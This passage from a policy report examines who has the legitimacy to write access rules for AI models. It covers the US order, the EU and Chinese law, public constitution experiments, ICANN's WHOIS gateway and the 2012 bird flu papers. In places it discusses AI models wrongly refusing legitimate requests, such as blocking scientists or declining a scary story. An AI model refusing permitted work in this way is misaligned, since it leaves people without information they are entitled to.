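### What depends on unnamed sources

The text of the order is public, and OpenAI has confirmed that it limited GPT-5.6. Some other common claims have less support.

In its complaint, Protect Democracy alleges "on information and belief" that OpenAI negotiated a private agreement with the government in June. Lawyers use this phrase for something their client believes but can't yet prove. The evidence that the framework exists was also thin at first, because it came from the official who spoke to reporters in August. The government's letter of 30 October now confirms the framework's title, date and length.

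In November, two former officials told the Associated Press, on condition of anonymity, that the administration had asked the leaders of the federal centre that tests AI models to report informally to a White House office (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, 2026). Their account is still unconfirmed. Critics fear that the arrangement could lead to political changes in the centre's findings, while others think it could bring the centre more money and influence. The article also reports, without relying on those officials, that the centre has stopped publishing its research, so outsiders have lost a source of evidence about whether the companies' rules work.

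### Developments since October

The administration has meanwhile encouraged companies to supervise themselves. On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page agreement. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord's commitments to internal controls, a team to monitor them and outside audits.

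On 3 December, officials and the companies set dates for carrying out the accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. The companies will also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

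An audit would be useful for discovering that a company was ignoring its own access rules. But the companies write the standards that the auditor will apply, so a company can pass the audit while following a rule that blocks too many legitimate scientists.

### EU and Chinese law

The EU's AI Act (2024) relies on companies' own access rules but gives a public authority more formal powers. If training a general-purpose model took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (a measure of computation), the Act presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities and so poses "systemic risk". Article 55 requires the provider of such a model to test it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, and report serious incidents. The Act doesn't specify who may ask a model about virology or hacking.

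Providers have more chance to object under the EU AI Act than under the US order. Article 52 lets them argue that a model above the threshold doesn't pose a systemic risk, and the European Commission has to publish a list of the models that do. If the Commission finds a serious risk, Article 93 allows it to require changes or have the model withdrawn. The right to object belongs to providers, so it doesn't help a scientist whose request a model has refused.

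Chinese law regulates model output more closely. Article 4 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) bans, among other things, content that incites the overthrow of the socialist system or endangers national security. Providers serving the Chinese public must stop generating any illegal content they discover and report it to the authorities.

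A Chinese standards committee added numerical targets in *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024). Models are tested on a list of questions they should refuse and a list they should answer. They should refuse at least 95% of the first list and no more than 5% of the second. The second target limits wrongful refusals, including those on subjects such as Chinese history and culture. But the provider compiles both lists, and a government that bans political criticism will count refusals to discuss such criticism as correct.

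### Who controls each rule

The table covers the rules for using AI models and the government decisions that affect them.

| Rule | Who writes it | Who can amend it | Who can see it | Who can appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's access rules | The company | The company | The public can see general policies, but not every criterion or threshold | Refused users, usually only to the company |
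| Threshold for covered models under Executive Order 14409 | US security agencies | The same agencies | Officials with clearance; developers may see assessments | The order provides no appeal |
| Framework for review before release | The Treasury, the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency, with White House offices | The same bodies | Officials and some companies | The order provides no appeal |
| List of trusted partners | The government and the developer | The government and the developer | Officials and the developer concerned | The order provides no appeal |
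| Export-control directive of June 2026 | The Commerce Department | The Commerce Department | Anthropic; the government has published no standard for using this power on AI models | Probably Anthropic, within the department |
| EU AI Act | The European Parliament and the Council | The same bodies; the Commission can adjust the computation threshold | Everyone | Providers, to the Commission and the EU courts |
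| China's 2023 measures | Seven government agencies | The same agencies | Everyone | Users can complain to the provider or the authorities |

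## Who would have the right to write the rules?

AI companies and a few government agencies have the power to set access rules, but that doesn't give them the right to. This right is called legitimacy, and a rule-setter can lack it even when its rules are good.

For example, nearly everyone would agree that a chatbot should refuse to explain how to make nerve gas, but far fewer would agree that the company safety team that wrote that rule should decide what hundreds of millions of people may learn about chemistry.

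### When power over information needs permission

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2022) says that A has power over B if A can shape B's prospects, options and beliefs while B can't do the same to A. He counts people who use power to settle and enforce an institution's norms as governing, whether they work for a state or a company. His examples of decisions that need explaining include which prompts ChatGPT will refuse.

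Lazar doesn't think power is always bad, but argues that it always needs a justification because it conflicts with democratic values. A might wrongly interfere with B, which threatens B's freedom. The two are also no longer equals, and a community that A controls doesn't govern itself. A full justification covers three things:

- What the power is for. It has to serve a good end.
- How people use it. They must stay within limits, follow clear public rules, treat like cases alike and answer to those who challenge them. Lazar calls this procedural legitimacy.
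- Who uses it. They must be the right people, which for governing means people whom the governed have authorised through a democratic process. Lazar calls this proper authority.

These standards become stricter as the stakes rise. A shop's chatbot that won't discuss a competitor's prices needs hardly any justification, but a gatekeeper that controlled what most scientists could learn about viruses would need a great deal. Lazar adds that decisions that matter little to each person can amount to a lot of power when one organisation makes millions of them.

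Some philosophers believe that anyone who uses power wisely has a right to it. Lazar disagrees, because people would have good reason to overthrow even a wise and kind dictator. On Lazar's view, an AI company can't earn the right to set access rules by making very few errors.

Someone who might die in an epidemic could reasonably prefer a competent rule-setter to an authorised one. Lazar's account leaves some room for this, because a sufficiently good end can override the democratic objections, but only if no less objectionable method would achieve something comparable. This exception, like the need for speed, could justify a company in blocking a new danger immediately, but hardly in keeping the power to decide permanently.

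Lazar also argues that people can authorise power only if they can find out about it. Suppose a town's computer secretly picks 100 residents to issue fines for littering and keeps no record of its choice. None of the 100 can prove that they have the job, so Lazar concludes that the town has not given them authority. The secret US framework for reviewing AI models has a similar weakness, since voters can't tell what they have supposedly authorised officials to do.

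A rule-setter wouldn't have to publish everything. Lazar accepts that some systems would be easy to exploit if everyone knew how they worked, and suggests explaining them to elected representatives in a secure setting, as armed forces do. The exact threshold of a classifier for pathogen questions could therefore stay secret from the public if a legislative committee could examine it.

### Do users consent through the terms of service?

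A company might reply that its users accepted its terms of service, so it only has to meet the standards in those terms. Lazar objects that a person's agreement can affect others who never agreed. When people share their data, for instance, a company can infer things about their friends, and nobody has the authority to accept that on a friend's behalf. Lazar also argues that consent counts only if there is a reasonable alternative, and that giving up digital services altogether is too great a burden to be one.

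The first objection is especially strong for dangerous information. A user who accepts a chatbot's terms can't consent for the people who would catch a virus that someone else made with the chatbot's help.

The second depends on the market, where a person who dislikes one chatbot's rules can now often try another, as El Touny did when Copilot refused to summarise an article. A gatekeeper that all the companies shared would remove this option, so it would need a better basis than consent. Lazar doesn't rule out more meaningful forms of consent but doubts that they could ever be the main source of authority.

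### Five possible rule-setters

On Lazar's account, legislatures have the strongest claim to write the rules because voters authorise and can remove them. They can also bind every holder, including companies that would never accept rules voluntarily.

The best argument for expert bodies is that access rules depend on facts most people can't assess. Few voters or politicians could say whether a dataset on how a virus binds to human cells is hazardous. This was part of the reasoning behind the proposed Pathogen Data Board. But experts have no special knowledge of how many wrongful refusals are worth accepting to prevent one wrongful release. They may also want access for their own work.

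A third option is to let the people with a stake write the rules together, as ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, does for some of its policies. These people know how a mistake would harm them, and a rule that patients, researchers and hospitals have all accepted is less likely to leave out somebody's interests. But it can be hard to decide who has a stake. The list is fairly short for a hospital's diabetes data but includes everyone alive for a method of altering viruses.

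Holders of information can argue that they are responsible for it. A hospital that promised its patients confidentiality has a duty to keep that promise, whatever a legislature or a panel of citizens would prefer. An AI company's claim is weaker, because it trained its model mostly on other people's writing and made those people no promise.

Finally, the public could write the rules directly, through a referendum or a randomly chosen group of citizens. Members of the citizens' group don't have to win re-election or sell a product, and they can spend weeks on a subject that a legislature might cover in an afternoon. But everyone else has to accept rules written by people they didn't choose.

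Each of these candidates faces at least one of two problems. The people a misuse would harm may live in other countries, and a majority may want to suppress lawful knowledge.

| Rule-setter | Do people abroad have a say? | What protects lawful but unpopular knowledge? |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature | No, because they can't vote | Courts that can strike down laws, where they exist |
| Expert body | Only if it has foreign members | A professional interest in research, mostly within the experts' own fields |
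| People with a stake | Yes, if someone counts them as having one | The members who need the knowledge, if they have a veto |
| Holders | Only as customers or business partners | Commercial demand, which may be small for unpopular subjects |
| Public | Only if organisers invite them | Little, unless the voting method protects minorities |

### People in other countries

A virus made in one country with a chatbot's help can kill people in another. Lazar argues that users can't accept harm on behalf of others. The argument seems to apply equally to a national electorate, since its voters can't accept the risk of an epidemic on behalf of people in other countries.

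Strict rules can also harm people abroad. Most of the users who lost access to Anthropic's models in the June shutdown had no vote in American elections. A refusal that a foreign government ordered for its own reasons could badly hurt a laboratory dealing with an outbreak.

The world has no legislature that could write these rules. An expert body could give seats to people from other countries, including poorer ones where a rule based on credentials would exclude many scientists. Governments could also negotiate a short list of minimum restrictions on information that could cause harm across borders, such as laboratory instructions for making a pandemic virus. Most countries have joined the Biological Weapons Convention, so they agree on at least the underlying aim.

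Such negotiations are slow, and a country that stayed out could undermine the whole agreement. But only a few countries have companies that train the most capable models, so an agreement among them would cover most of the risk for now. The agreement would become less effective as people elsewhere built or downloaded similar models.

### The human-rights test

Majorities have often wanted to restrict lawful knowledge, for example about contraception, evolution or homosexuality. A legislature could restrict access to any of this knowledge with full democratic authority. Human-rights law offers a limit that applies no matter who writes the rule.

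The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that most countries have joined, protects the freedom to seek, receive and share information across borders. Wisniak (2025) explains in *Algorithmic Gatekeepers* that any restriction on this freedom must have a clear basis in law. It must also be necessary for, and proportionate to, one of the aims the treaty lists: protecting the rights and reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or morals.

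Consider how this test would apply to a simple access rule, "Refuse questions about dangerous viruses."

A rule that a company wrote on its own would have no basis in law. The treaty binds governments, while companies have a less strict responsibility to respect human rights under United Nations principles. Wisniak notes that platforms may enforce stricter standards than human-rights law requires, but that their rules should still be necessary, proportionate and non-discriminatory. If a government imposed the rule, the wording would probably fail because it is too vague. Measles is dangerous, and so is influenza for some patients, so nobody could predict which questions the gatekeeper would refuse.

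The aim is acceptable because the list includes public health and national security. A government that used the same rule to hide its mistakes during an outbreak would fail this stage.

The rule also fails on necessity. Textbooks explain how measles spreads, so refusing to answer would prevent no harm. For hazardous questions, a milder measure may be available, such as answering only people with a suitable credential.

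The rule could easily be disproportionate, causing more deaths than it prevented. It would stop a parent from finding out whether a child with measles should stay at home, and a nurse from asking how to treat an Ebola patient safely.

A better version would be "Refuse laboratory instructions for making a virus on the published list more transmissible between people or resistant to vaccines, unless the requester has a biosafety credential." This rule would have a clear legal basis if a legislature enacted it or authorised a regulator to do so. The parent and the nurse would get their answers. The rule's necessity would still depend on whether an AI model gives a would-be attacker much more help than a library does, and its proportionality would depend on whether independent scientists could realistically obtain the credential. Fair-minded reviewers might disagree on either point.

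The test therefore rules out many bad rules and forces a government to give reasons for the rest, but it doesn't replace a rule-setter. Automated systems make the test harder to apply because, as Wisniak points out, they often lack the transparency needed to show that a restriction meets the conditions. A regulator that knew the text of the virus rule but not how often the classifier refused harmless questions couldn't judge whether the rule was proportionate in practice.

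Including morals in the list of aims is also a weakness, because a government could cite them to block information about contraception. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, has said that restrictions meant to protect morals must not rest on the principles of a single tradition. That standard would rule out many such restrictions, but the committee cannot enforce its views.

### Making the rules where people already expect them

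In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026) calls power legitimate if the people subject to it widely believe that its use is rightful. Abiri argues that good performance doesn't guarantee this belief. Social media let far more people publish, but many of them still questioned why a handful of companies should control what others saw.

Abiri's principle of integration is that important AI rules should come from institutions a community already accepts as rule-makers, so that everyone can see who wrote them. For a government's own AI systems, this means statutes or ordinary agency rule-making. For private companies whose systems affect the public, it could mean industry codes supervised by a regulator, or rules from municipal bodies or professional orders with public duties. These institutions would take public input, publish their reasons, review the rules on a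 fixed schedule and respond to petitions for change.

Under this principle, an AI company couldn't solve the problem by setting up its own version of a court. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews some of the company's decisions about posts, follows careful procedures and publishes its reasoning. Abiri thinks such procedures can justify how a company moderates speech but don't explain why it should have that much power over speech.

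Integration fits the hospital example well, because a medical regulator could approve a code for access to genetic data, and patients and researchers would know where to complain about it. It fits less well where no trusted institution exists. Abiri concedes that no single set of rules is likely to be accepted everywhere, and suggests that a national or municipal body could write basic rules for a model, with local additions elsewhere. Local additions would suit questions about medicines or elections, where a country mostly bears the consequences of its own rules, but they wouldn't protect anyone from a neighbour's lax rules on viruses.

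Measuring legitimacy by belief also carries a danger. Abiri cites research by Fu, Xu and Zhang, who found that putting a policy into legal form made it seem more legitimate to people in China, even without independent courts or guaranteed rights, and that this held for online censorship too. Fair treatment had a larger effect than legal form, but the finding still shows that people can accept a gatekeeper that withholds what they have a right to know. Abiri warns against using legal forms as decoration and says that legitimacy based on form alone is fragile. A rule-setter that followed the principle of integration would therefore still need the human-rights test.

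### A constitution that the public writes

*Public Constitutional AI* (Abiri, 2024) is an earlier and more ambitious proposal. It starts from Anthropic's method of training a model to follow a written list of principles, which Abiri praises for making the principles visible. But Abiri identifies two remaining deficits. The opacity deficit is that people still can't follow the reasoning behind a particular decision. The political community deficit is that a company, not a self-governing community, chose the principles.

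Under public constitutional AI, the people of a country would draft the principles through public hearings, citizens' assemblies and online consultations. Every developer of a frontier model operating there would be required, or given strong incentives, to use those principles in training. The proposal also includes special AI courts and a system for checking compliance.

Abiri calls this a thought experiment because it assumes that AI will transform power in digital societies and that training on a constitution works as its developers claim. The second assumption may be wrong, so a citizens' assembly would have to approve the text and also test the trained model, like the hospital committee with its 50 difficult requests.

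A national constitution might also contain a majority's prejudices, and it would apply to all the large models at once. If it wrongly prohibited a subject, people there couldn't turn to a more permissive company. This makes the voting method very important, and a few experiments have tried to design one that protects minorities.

### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked members of the American public to write principles for a chatbot. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, explain the process:

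1. A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults who resembled the population in age, gender, income and location. The researchers excluded people who weren't familiar with generative AI.
2. Participants voted on statements such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things", and could add their own. The researchers wrote 21 statements to start the process. Participants contributed 1,127 and cast 38,252 votes.
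3. The researchers removed statements that were duplicates, offensive, irrelevant or impossible to understand, which left 275.
4. Software divided the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns and scored every statement by its support in both.
5. The researchers merged the highest-scoring statements, reworded them as 75 principles and trained a model on them.

The score in step 4, called group-aware consensus, multiplies the level of agreement in one group by the level in the other:

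GAC = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

A statement supported by 95% of group A and 40% of group B would score only 0.38, although it could easily win an ordinary vote. One with 90% and 80% support would score 0.72, just below the cut-off of 0.723. The researchers chose that cut-off so that the public's constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process is still a kind of majority rule. The scoring partly answers the objection, because a large group can't simply outvote a smaller one. But it protects only groups that the software detects. A sample of 1,002 adults might not include a virologist, so both groups could agree to refuse all questions about viruses without anyone there to explain the drawbacks.

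Participants agreed more than one might expect, with a median score of 0.70. Only about half the ideas in their constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's, and theirs put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. However, the method produces agreement partly by dropping whatever people disagree about. Their constitution left out both the statement that AI should put the common good before individual rights and the statement that it should put individual liberty before collective welfare, but access rules often require a choice between the two.

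Huang and colleagues then compared the model trained on the public's principles with an otherwise identical one trained on Anthropic's. The two did about equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and human raters noticed little difference in how helpful or harmless they were. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test.

The public's model also treated some requests for information differently. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was fake, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model declined to give a view. But the public's model refused to tell a scary story about death, while the other model told one. One of the public's principles was to choose the response that is "least scary", a minor example of how a rule that sounds harmless to almost everyone can block something lawful.

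Two other principles conflict directly on access. One rules out advice that helps with unlawful acts, and another favours responses that follow the conversation "without filter". Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left the model to resolve such conflicts. They also had no direct measure of how well it followed the principles, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had not yet investigated whether a model trained this way obeys any particular principle.

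According to the instructions, participants would play a part in decisions at a leading AI laboratory. The project seems to have had little effect on Anthropic's products. In its 2024 model card for Claude 3, the company mentions one principle added from the project, on respect for disability rights.

### OpenAI's grants and surveys

In 2023, OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to develop democratic ways of deciding how AI should behave, but said the results wouldn't be binding. One of these projects came closer than Anthropic's to writing access rules. Andrew Konya and colleagues, in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023), asked Americans to develop guidelines for what an AI assistant should say about medical advice, vaccines, and wars. AI software helped identify points of agreement and turn them into draft policies, which experts and members of the public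 then revised.

Between 75% and 81% of participants supported the final guidelines, including at least 70% of every demographic group the team measured. A round with more than 1,500 people took about two weeks and cost around $10,000, so expense is not a convincing reason to avoid public drafting. But people may approve a guideline without agreeing on how it applies to a difficult case.

OpenAI later ran its own study, using specific cases instead of general statements. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. All participants had to be able to read English. Each looked at 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each prompt and explained the choice.

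OpenAI then had a model rank the same answers according to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. People agreed with this ranking about 80% of the time. Participants never reviewed the Model Spec itself, so the figure doesn't directly measure support for it. The model had also been trained on earlier data on human preferences, which OpenAI says probably influenced how it interpreted the document and could have inflated the agreement.

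The main disagreements were over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. These subjects are closer to access rules than most of the others because they concern which content a model will produce.

Researchers and AI systems used the answers to propose changes to the Model Spec, and OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI collective alignment model spec update survey input from 1,000 global participants*, the company didn't adopt participants' wishes for tailored political content or erotica. Nobody asked the participants whether the final changes matched what they had meant. OpenAI's account doesn't include a before-and-after test of a model trained on the revised Model Spec.

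### Newer studies

Later work has collected better information about what people want. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) combines disputed prompts with written criteria that record why people preferred an answer. This would be useful for a gatekeeper, because two people can oppose the same refusal for different reasons. One may think the information is harmless, while the other thinks it is dangerous but should be available to a doctor. A rule-setter would need to respond differently to each.

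*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 15,000 people in representative samples from five countries. It found that people's preferences vary much more than the answers of current language models do. Zhang and colleagues also released a dataset of 233,319 comparisons between answers.

This is much better for studying differences between countries than a sample of 1,002 Americans or 1,000 readers of English. But the participants only compared answers, so somebody else would still have to decide what rules to write based on their preferences.

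### What participants actually decided

These experiments show that ordinary people can produce usable rules for an AI model quickly and cheaply, and that a model trained on those rules can perform as well as one trained on a company's rules. They are much weaker evidence that the public can decide who may learn what information. Most of the questions were about how a model should behave in general, such as whether it should be polite or impartial, and nobody had to decide how many biologists a system should wrongly refuse to stop one attacker.

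The sponsors also controlled much of the process. In both companies' studies, the sponsor or its partners decided whom to recruit, and researchers chose the opening statements or the prompts. The companies then decided what to do with the results. In Lazar's terms, the public advised the people in power but did not authorise them.

Huang and colleagues admit many of these limits. They don't claim that their participants represent the will of the American public, and they published their data so that others could check or repeat the work. They also argue that the process was fair in one important respect, because every participant had an equal chance to propose and vote. This is a reasonable defence of an experiment, but it doesn't cover the decisions the researchers made before and after the voting.

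OpenAI defends its internal review by arguing that participants judged answers one at a time and couldn't see some of the risks. For instance, a person might want help with a single political message without considering that someone could use the same feature to manipulate millions of voters. OpenAI also calls the study an early experiment and admits that a process with so many automated parts may not provide enough legitimacy.

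The point about hidden risks is a good one, but it is at least as strong a reason to give participants more information as to leave the decision to the company. Citizens' assemblies routinely hear from experts before they vote. Under Abiri's standard, an institution that receives public input should either adopt the result or justify departing from it. OpenAI explained some of its refusals, but it had no duty to, and it could ignore the next survey without telling anyone.

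An experiment on access rules could come closer to that standard. An independent body could choose participants from several countries, including some whose work the rules would restrict. After hearing from biologists and security specialists, participants could decide how to handle a set of difficult requests. They could also choose between real classifier settings, knowing how many wrongful refusals and wrongful releases to expect from each. The company would promise beforehand to use the chosen setting for a fixed period, unless it published its reasons for refusing and an outside reviewer accepted them.

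## How have shared access rules been written and changed in practice?

Whoever writes the rules for a shared gatekeeper will have to change them as laws, risks and technology change. ICANN has been trying since 2018 to agree on rules for a central gateway to data about domain name owners, and its board sent the plan back for revision in March 2026. A US advisory board on biosecurity moved much faster in 2012, when it reversed its public advice on two bird flu papers in just over three months.

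### ICANN's emergency rule

For many years, anyone could look up who owned a domain name in a public directory called WHOIS. Police, trademark lawyers and security researchers relied on it. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, was due to apply from 25 May 2018, but ICANN's contracts still required the companies that sell and manage domain names to publish their customers' details.

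On 17 May 2018, the ICANN board adopted a Temporary Specification that let these companies hide most personal data. ICANN's contracts allow the board to make such an emergency rule without the usual consultation, but only by a two-thirds vote. The rule lapses after a year, and the board must reaffirm it every 90 days until then. The board must also start the ordinary policy process immediately.

The deadline had some effect. ICANN's Generic Names Supporting Organization (GNSO), which develops policy for domain endings such as .com, appointed a team to write a permanent rule, and the board adopted most of the team's recommendations ten days before the emergency rule expired. Putting them into practice took much longer. The emergency rule was meant to last one year, but an interim policy kept its substance in force until August 2025, seven years after the rule took effect.

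### Who planned the gateway

The team then spent more than a year considering who should see the hidden data. It proposed a System for Standardized Access/Disclosure (SSAD) in the GNSO's *Final Report of the Temporary Specification for gTLD Registration Data Phase 2* (2020).

Most GNSO policy groups are open to anyone, but it limited membership of this one to save time. Nine groups appointed members: registrars (which sell domain names), registries (which run domain endings such as .com), governments, business users, intellectual property owners, internet service providers, non-commercial users, ordinary internet users and security experts. The members spent more than 230 hours in full meetings.

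The data was about domain name owners, but they had no seat of their own. Non-commercial users and registries argued for the owners' privacy. The committee for ordinary internet users also works on behalf of owners, but it stated that it puts the billions of people who don't own a domain first when the two groups' needs differ.

### How the gateway would have worked

Some members wanted ICANN or a contractor to decide every request, while others wanted to leave both the requests and the decisions to the registrars and registries. They settled on a compromise:

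1. An accreditation authority confirms the requester's identity and issues a credential.
2. The requester sends a standard form to the central gateway and states a purpose and a legal basis.
3. The gateway checks the credential and the form, then forwards the request, usually to the registrar that sold the domain name.
4. The registrar decides, and sends any data directly to the requester.
5. The gateway records the request and the outcome.

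Registrars wanted to keep deciding whether to release data because they expected to be liable for wrongful releases. The team's lawyers had advised that data protection authorities would probably still hold registrars responsible even if a central system made the decisions instead.

Four types of request were to receive an automatic decision from the first day:

- Requests from police and other law enforcement bodies with jurisdiction and a confirmed legal basis.
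- Requests from investigators looking into whether ICANN, a registrar or a registry had broken data protection law.
- Requests for the owner's city alone, to help someone decide whether to pursue a legal claim or to compile statistics.
- Requests for a record that contained no personal data and that the company had disclosed before.

The team chose these because its lawyers thought the GDPR allowed each to be fully automated. Business users and intellectual property owners had also wanted central decisions on clear-cut cases of phishing and of domain names that matched a trademark, but the team left both out.

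A registrar that found automation unlawful or unexpectedly risky could notify ICANN, with supporting documents. The gateway would have to stop automating those requests for that registrar at once. ICANN would invite comments from the people affected and could reverse an exemption that turned out to be mistaken or abusive.

### The committee that was to amend the rules

The team expected the list of automated requests to change, so it proposed a standing committee with members from the same nine groups. Any member could raise a topic, and it would go on the agenda if one other group supported it. The gateway was also to publish quarterly figures on requests, refusals and response times, which the committee could have used.

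Approving a change was much harder than proposing one. The committee would need a consensus of the nine groups, which had to include the registrars and registries. The GNSO Council, which manages ICANN's policy work, would then vote. A proposal that changed the policy itself, and not only how ICANN carried it out, would have to wait for a future policy process, which could take years. The team never settled whether adding a new category of automated request would change the policy or only how it was carried out.

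The plan therefore made it easy to restrict automatic access and hard to widen it. One registrar could stop automatic access to its own customers' data by sending a letter, but adding a category for everyone required agreement from nearly every group. Some imbalance makes sense, because nobody can take back a wrongful release. But the exemptions had no expiry date, and the registrar that benefited from one was responsible for telling ICANN when it no longer applied.

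### Where the groups disagreed

The chair recorded the level of agreement on each of the 18 recommendations for the gateway.

| Level of agreement | Subjects |
|---|---|
| Full consensus | Accreditation (two recommendations), content of requests, acknowledgement of requests, terms of use, limits on queries, logs, audits, public reports |
| Consensus | Purposes a requester may give |
| Strong support but significant opposition | Responses to requests, how registrars decide, automation, response times, duties when disclosing data, the standing committee |
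| No agreement | Which requests are urgent, who pays |

The groups agreed most easily on records and paperwork. They disagreed about the questions that matter most to a requester: who decides, how quickly, who pays, and how the rules could change.

Business users and intellectual property owners opposed much of the plan. They complained that it only created a central place to submit requests and left the decisions to more than 2,000 companies, none of which had to employ a lawyer or a privacy specialist. The committee for ordinary internet users feared that ICANN would end up with "a glorified, overly complex and very expensive ticketing system".

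The standing committee caused particular resentment. Several groups had accepted the compromise because they expected the gateway to automate more decisions over time. The registries replied that they had never promised this. They thought the law was at least as likely to require less automation in future, and they refused to let a committee control their legal obligations.

Both positions are reasonable, and the plan was vague enough that each side believed it had won. A group that accepts a rule it dislikes because it expects to change it later needs to know exactly how the change would happen. The members discovered that they disagreed about the amendment procedure only after building the rest of the plan on it.

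### What the gateway would have cost

According to a GNSO (2021) policy briefing, the GNSO Council approved the plan by a supermajority in September 2020 but asked to discuss the plan's finances with the ICANN board. CircleID, a site that covers internet policy, reported that the representatives of business users and intellectual property owners voted against it.

The board then ordered a study of what the system would involve. ICANN's *System for Standardized Access/Disclosure (SSAD) Operational Design Assessment (ODA)* (2022) describes 60 processes and eight types of participant. ICANN estimated that the gateway would take five to six years to develop and launch, and would cost $20 million to $27 million to build and $14 million to $106 million a year to run.

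The cost estimates varied so widely because nobody knew how many people would use the gateway. The trade news site Domain Incite reported that the estimates assumed between 25,000 and three million users. If the lowest cost goes with the fewest users and the highest with the most, the yearly cost per user would have been about $560 with 25,000 users and $35 with three million. ICANN planned to recover the money through fees, so low demand would have meant high fees, which could have reduced demand further.

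The GNSO Council asked the board to postpone its decision while ICANN tested a simpler system. Murphy (2022) reported in *Whois Disclosure System to cost up to $3.3 million* that this amount would cover development and two years of operation.

### What the simpler service showed

ICANN launched the Registration Data Request Service (RDRS) in November 2023. It sends requests on a standard form to the registrar, which decides whether to disclose the data. Registrars can choose whether to take part. Nobody checks the requester's identity, no decisions are automatic, and registrars have no deadline to respond.

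In the service's first year, people looked up more than 22,000 domain names and sent 2,260 requests for data, according to the GNSO's *RDRS Standing Committee Findings Report* (2025). Even if every request had come from a different person, there would have been less than a tenth as many requesters as the lowest number of users in ICANN's cost study. At that rate, a two-year budget of $3.3 million would come to about $730 per request. RrSG (2025), which represents registrars, concluded that the service costs more than it is worth.

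But low use of a voluntary service is weak evidence of low demand for a compulsory one, because people who expect no useful answer may not bother to ask. Domain Incite reported that some large registrars had dropped out. Many domain owners also use a privacy service that puts its own details in the record, so a successful request may reveal only the name of that service.

The pilot's year of real requests provided evidence about two rules that two years of negotiation could not. In 2020, every group supported a central authority to accredit all requesters. ICANN's cost study found this to be one of the most expensive parts of the plan, and the pilot then worked without it. The committee that monitored the pilot now suggests checking the identity of particular groups, beginning with law enforcement. The pilot did support using a standard request form, which the committee wants to keep.

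### The board's decision in 2026

The committee advised the board to reject all 18 recommendations together, because the original team had designed them as a package. Rejection would allow the GNSO to revise them under ICANN's bylaws. The GNSO Council discussed the request with board members in February 2026, and on 12 March the board voted not to adopt the recommendations.

The board's chair explained the decision in a letter to the GNSO Council. Sinha (2026), in *GNSO Expedited Policy Development Process (EPDP) Phase 2 Final Report*, asks for four things in the revised plan:

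- All registrars must take part.
- The plan must explain how the system handles domains registered through a registrar's own privacy service.
- Registrars must give a proper answer to urgent requests by an agreed deadline, if the requester's identity has been confirmed.
- The system must confirm the identity of law enforcement bodies first, and of other groups later.

A new team has until February 2027 to propose revisions, and the pilot service will continue until November 2027. The GNSO instructed the team not to use the vote to reopen old compromises. That will be difficult because the board's requests concern some of the subjects the groups disagreed on most. ICANN's *GNSO SSAD Supplemental Recommendations Session (3 of 3)* (2026) records the team discussing how to rank urgent requests in June 2026. The original team had failed to agree on the same question six years earlier.

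### The two bird flu papers

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity advises the US government on dual-use research but has no power to stop a publication. In autumn 2011, the government asked it to review two unpublished papers on whether H5N1 bird flu could spread between mammals. Ron Fouchier's team in the Netherlands had submitted one to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin the other to *Nature*. The NIH had funded both. H5N1 rarely infects people, but it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections.

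The board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions and leave out details that could help someone repeat the experiments. The government announced this advice in December. Board members later explained in both journals that they thought the possible harm from full publication was greater than the benefit.

Because the missing details might help public health scientists recognise a dangerous change in the wild virus, the government said it would set up a way to share them with selected scientists, which would have been a small system of tiered access. The editor of *Science* made the journal's cooperation depend heavily on a clear plan for this sharing.

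Nobody built a system in time to share the details only with the scientists who needed them. Those scientists worked in many countries, so officials would have had to agree on who qualified and who would check them. Export-control law could apply to sending the details abroad, and US freedom of information law might require an agency holding them to release them. In February 2012, the World Health Organization brought together 22 people in Geneva, mostly flu researchers and public health specialists. They concluded that such a system could not be ready soon, and preferred to delay the papers and eventually publish them in full.

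The NIH asked the advisory board to review both papers again in March, after the teams had revised them. The board voted unanimously in favour of publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 in favour of publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's, with some further clarification.

The board gave several reasons for changing its advice. It thought the revised papers did not contain information that would immediately enable someone to cause harm. It had also heard new evidence, some of it in a closed briefing, that the findings could improve monitoring of the virus. Countries also need to share information freely to prepare for a pandemic, and the board didn't want to undermine that. The government accepted the advice in April. Fouchier also needed an export licence from the Dutch government, which granted it that month, and both papers had appeared by the end of June.

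Several things had changed at once, so it is hard to know which reason mattered most. The board had different texts and new evidence. It had also lost its preferred option, since publishing only part of the papers made much less sense if the right scientists couldn't obtain the rest. Some members might have voted differently if a working system for restricted access had existed.

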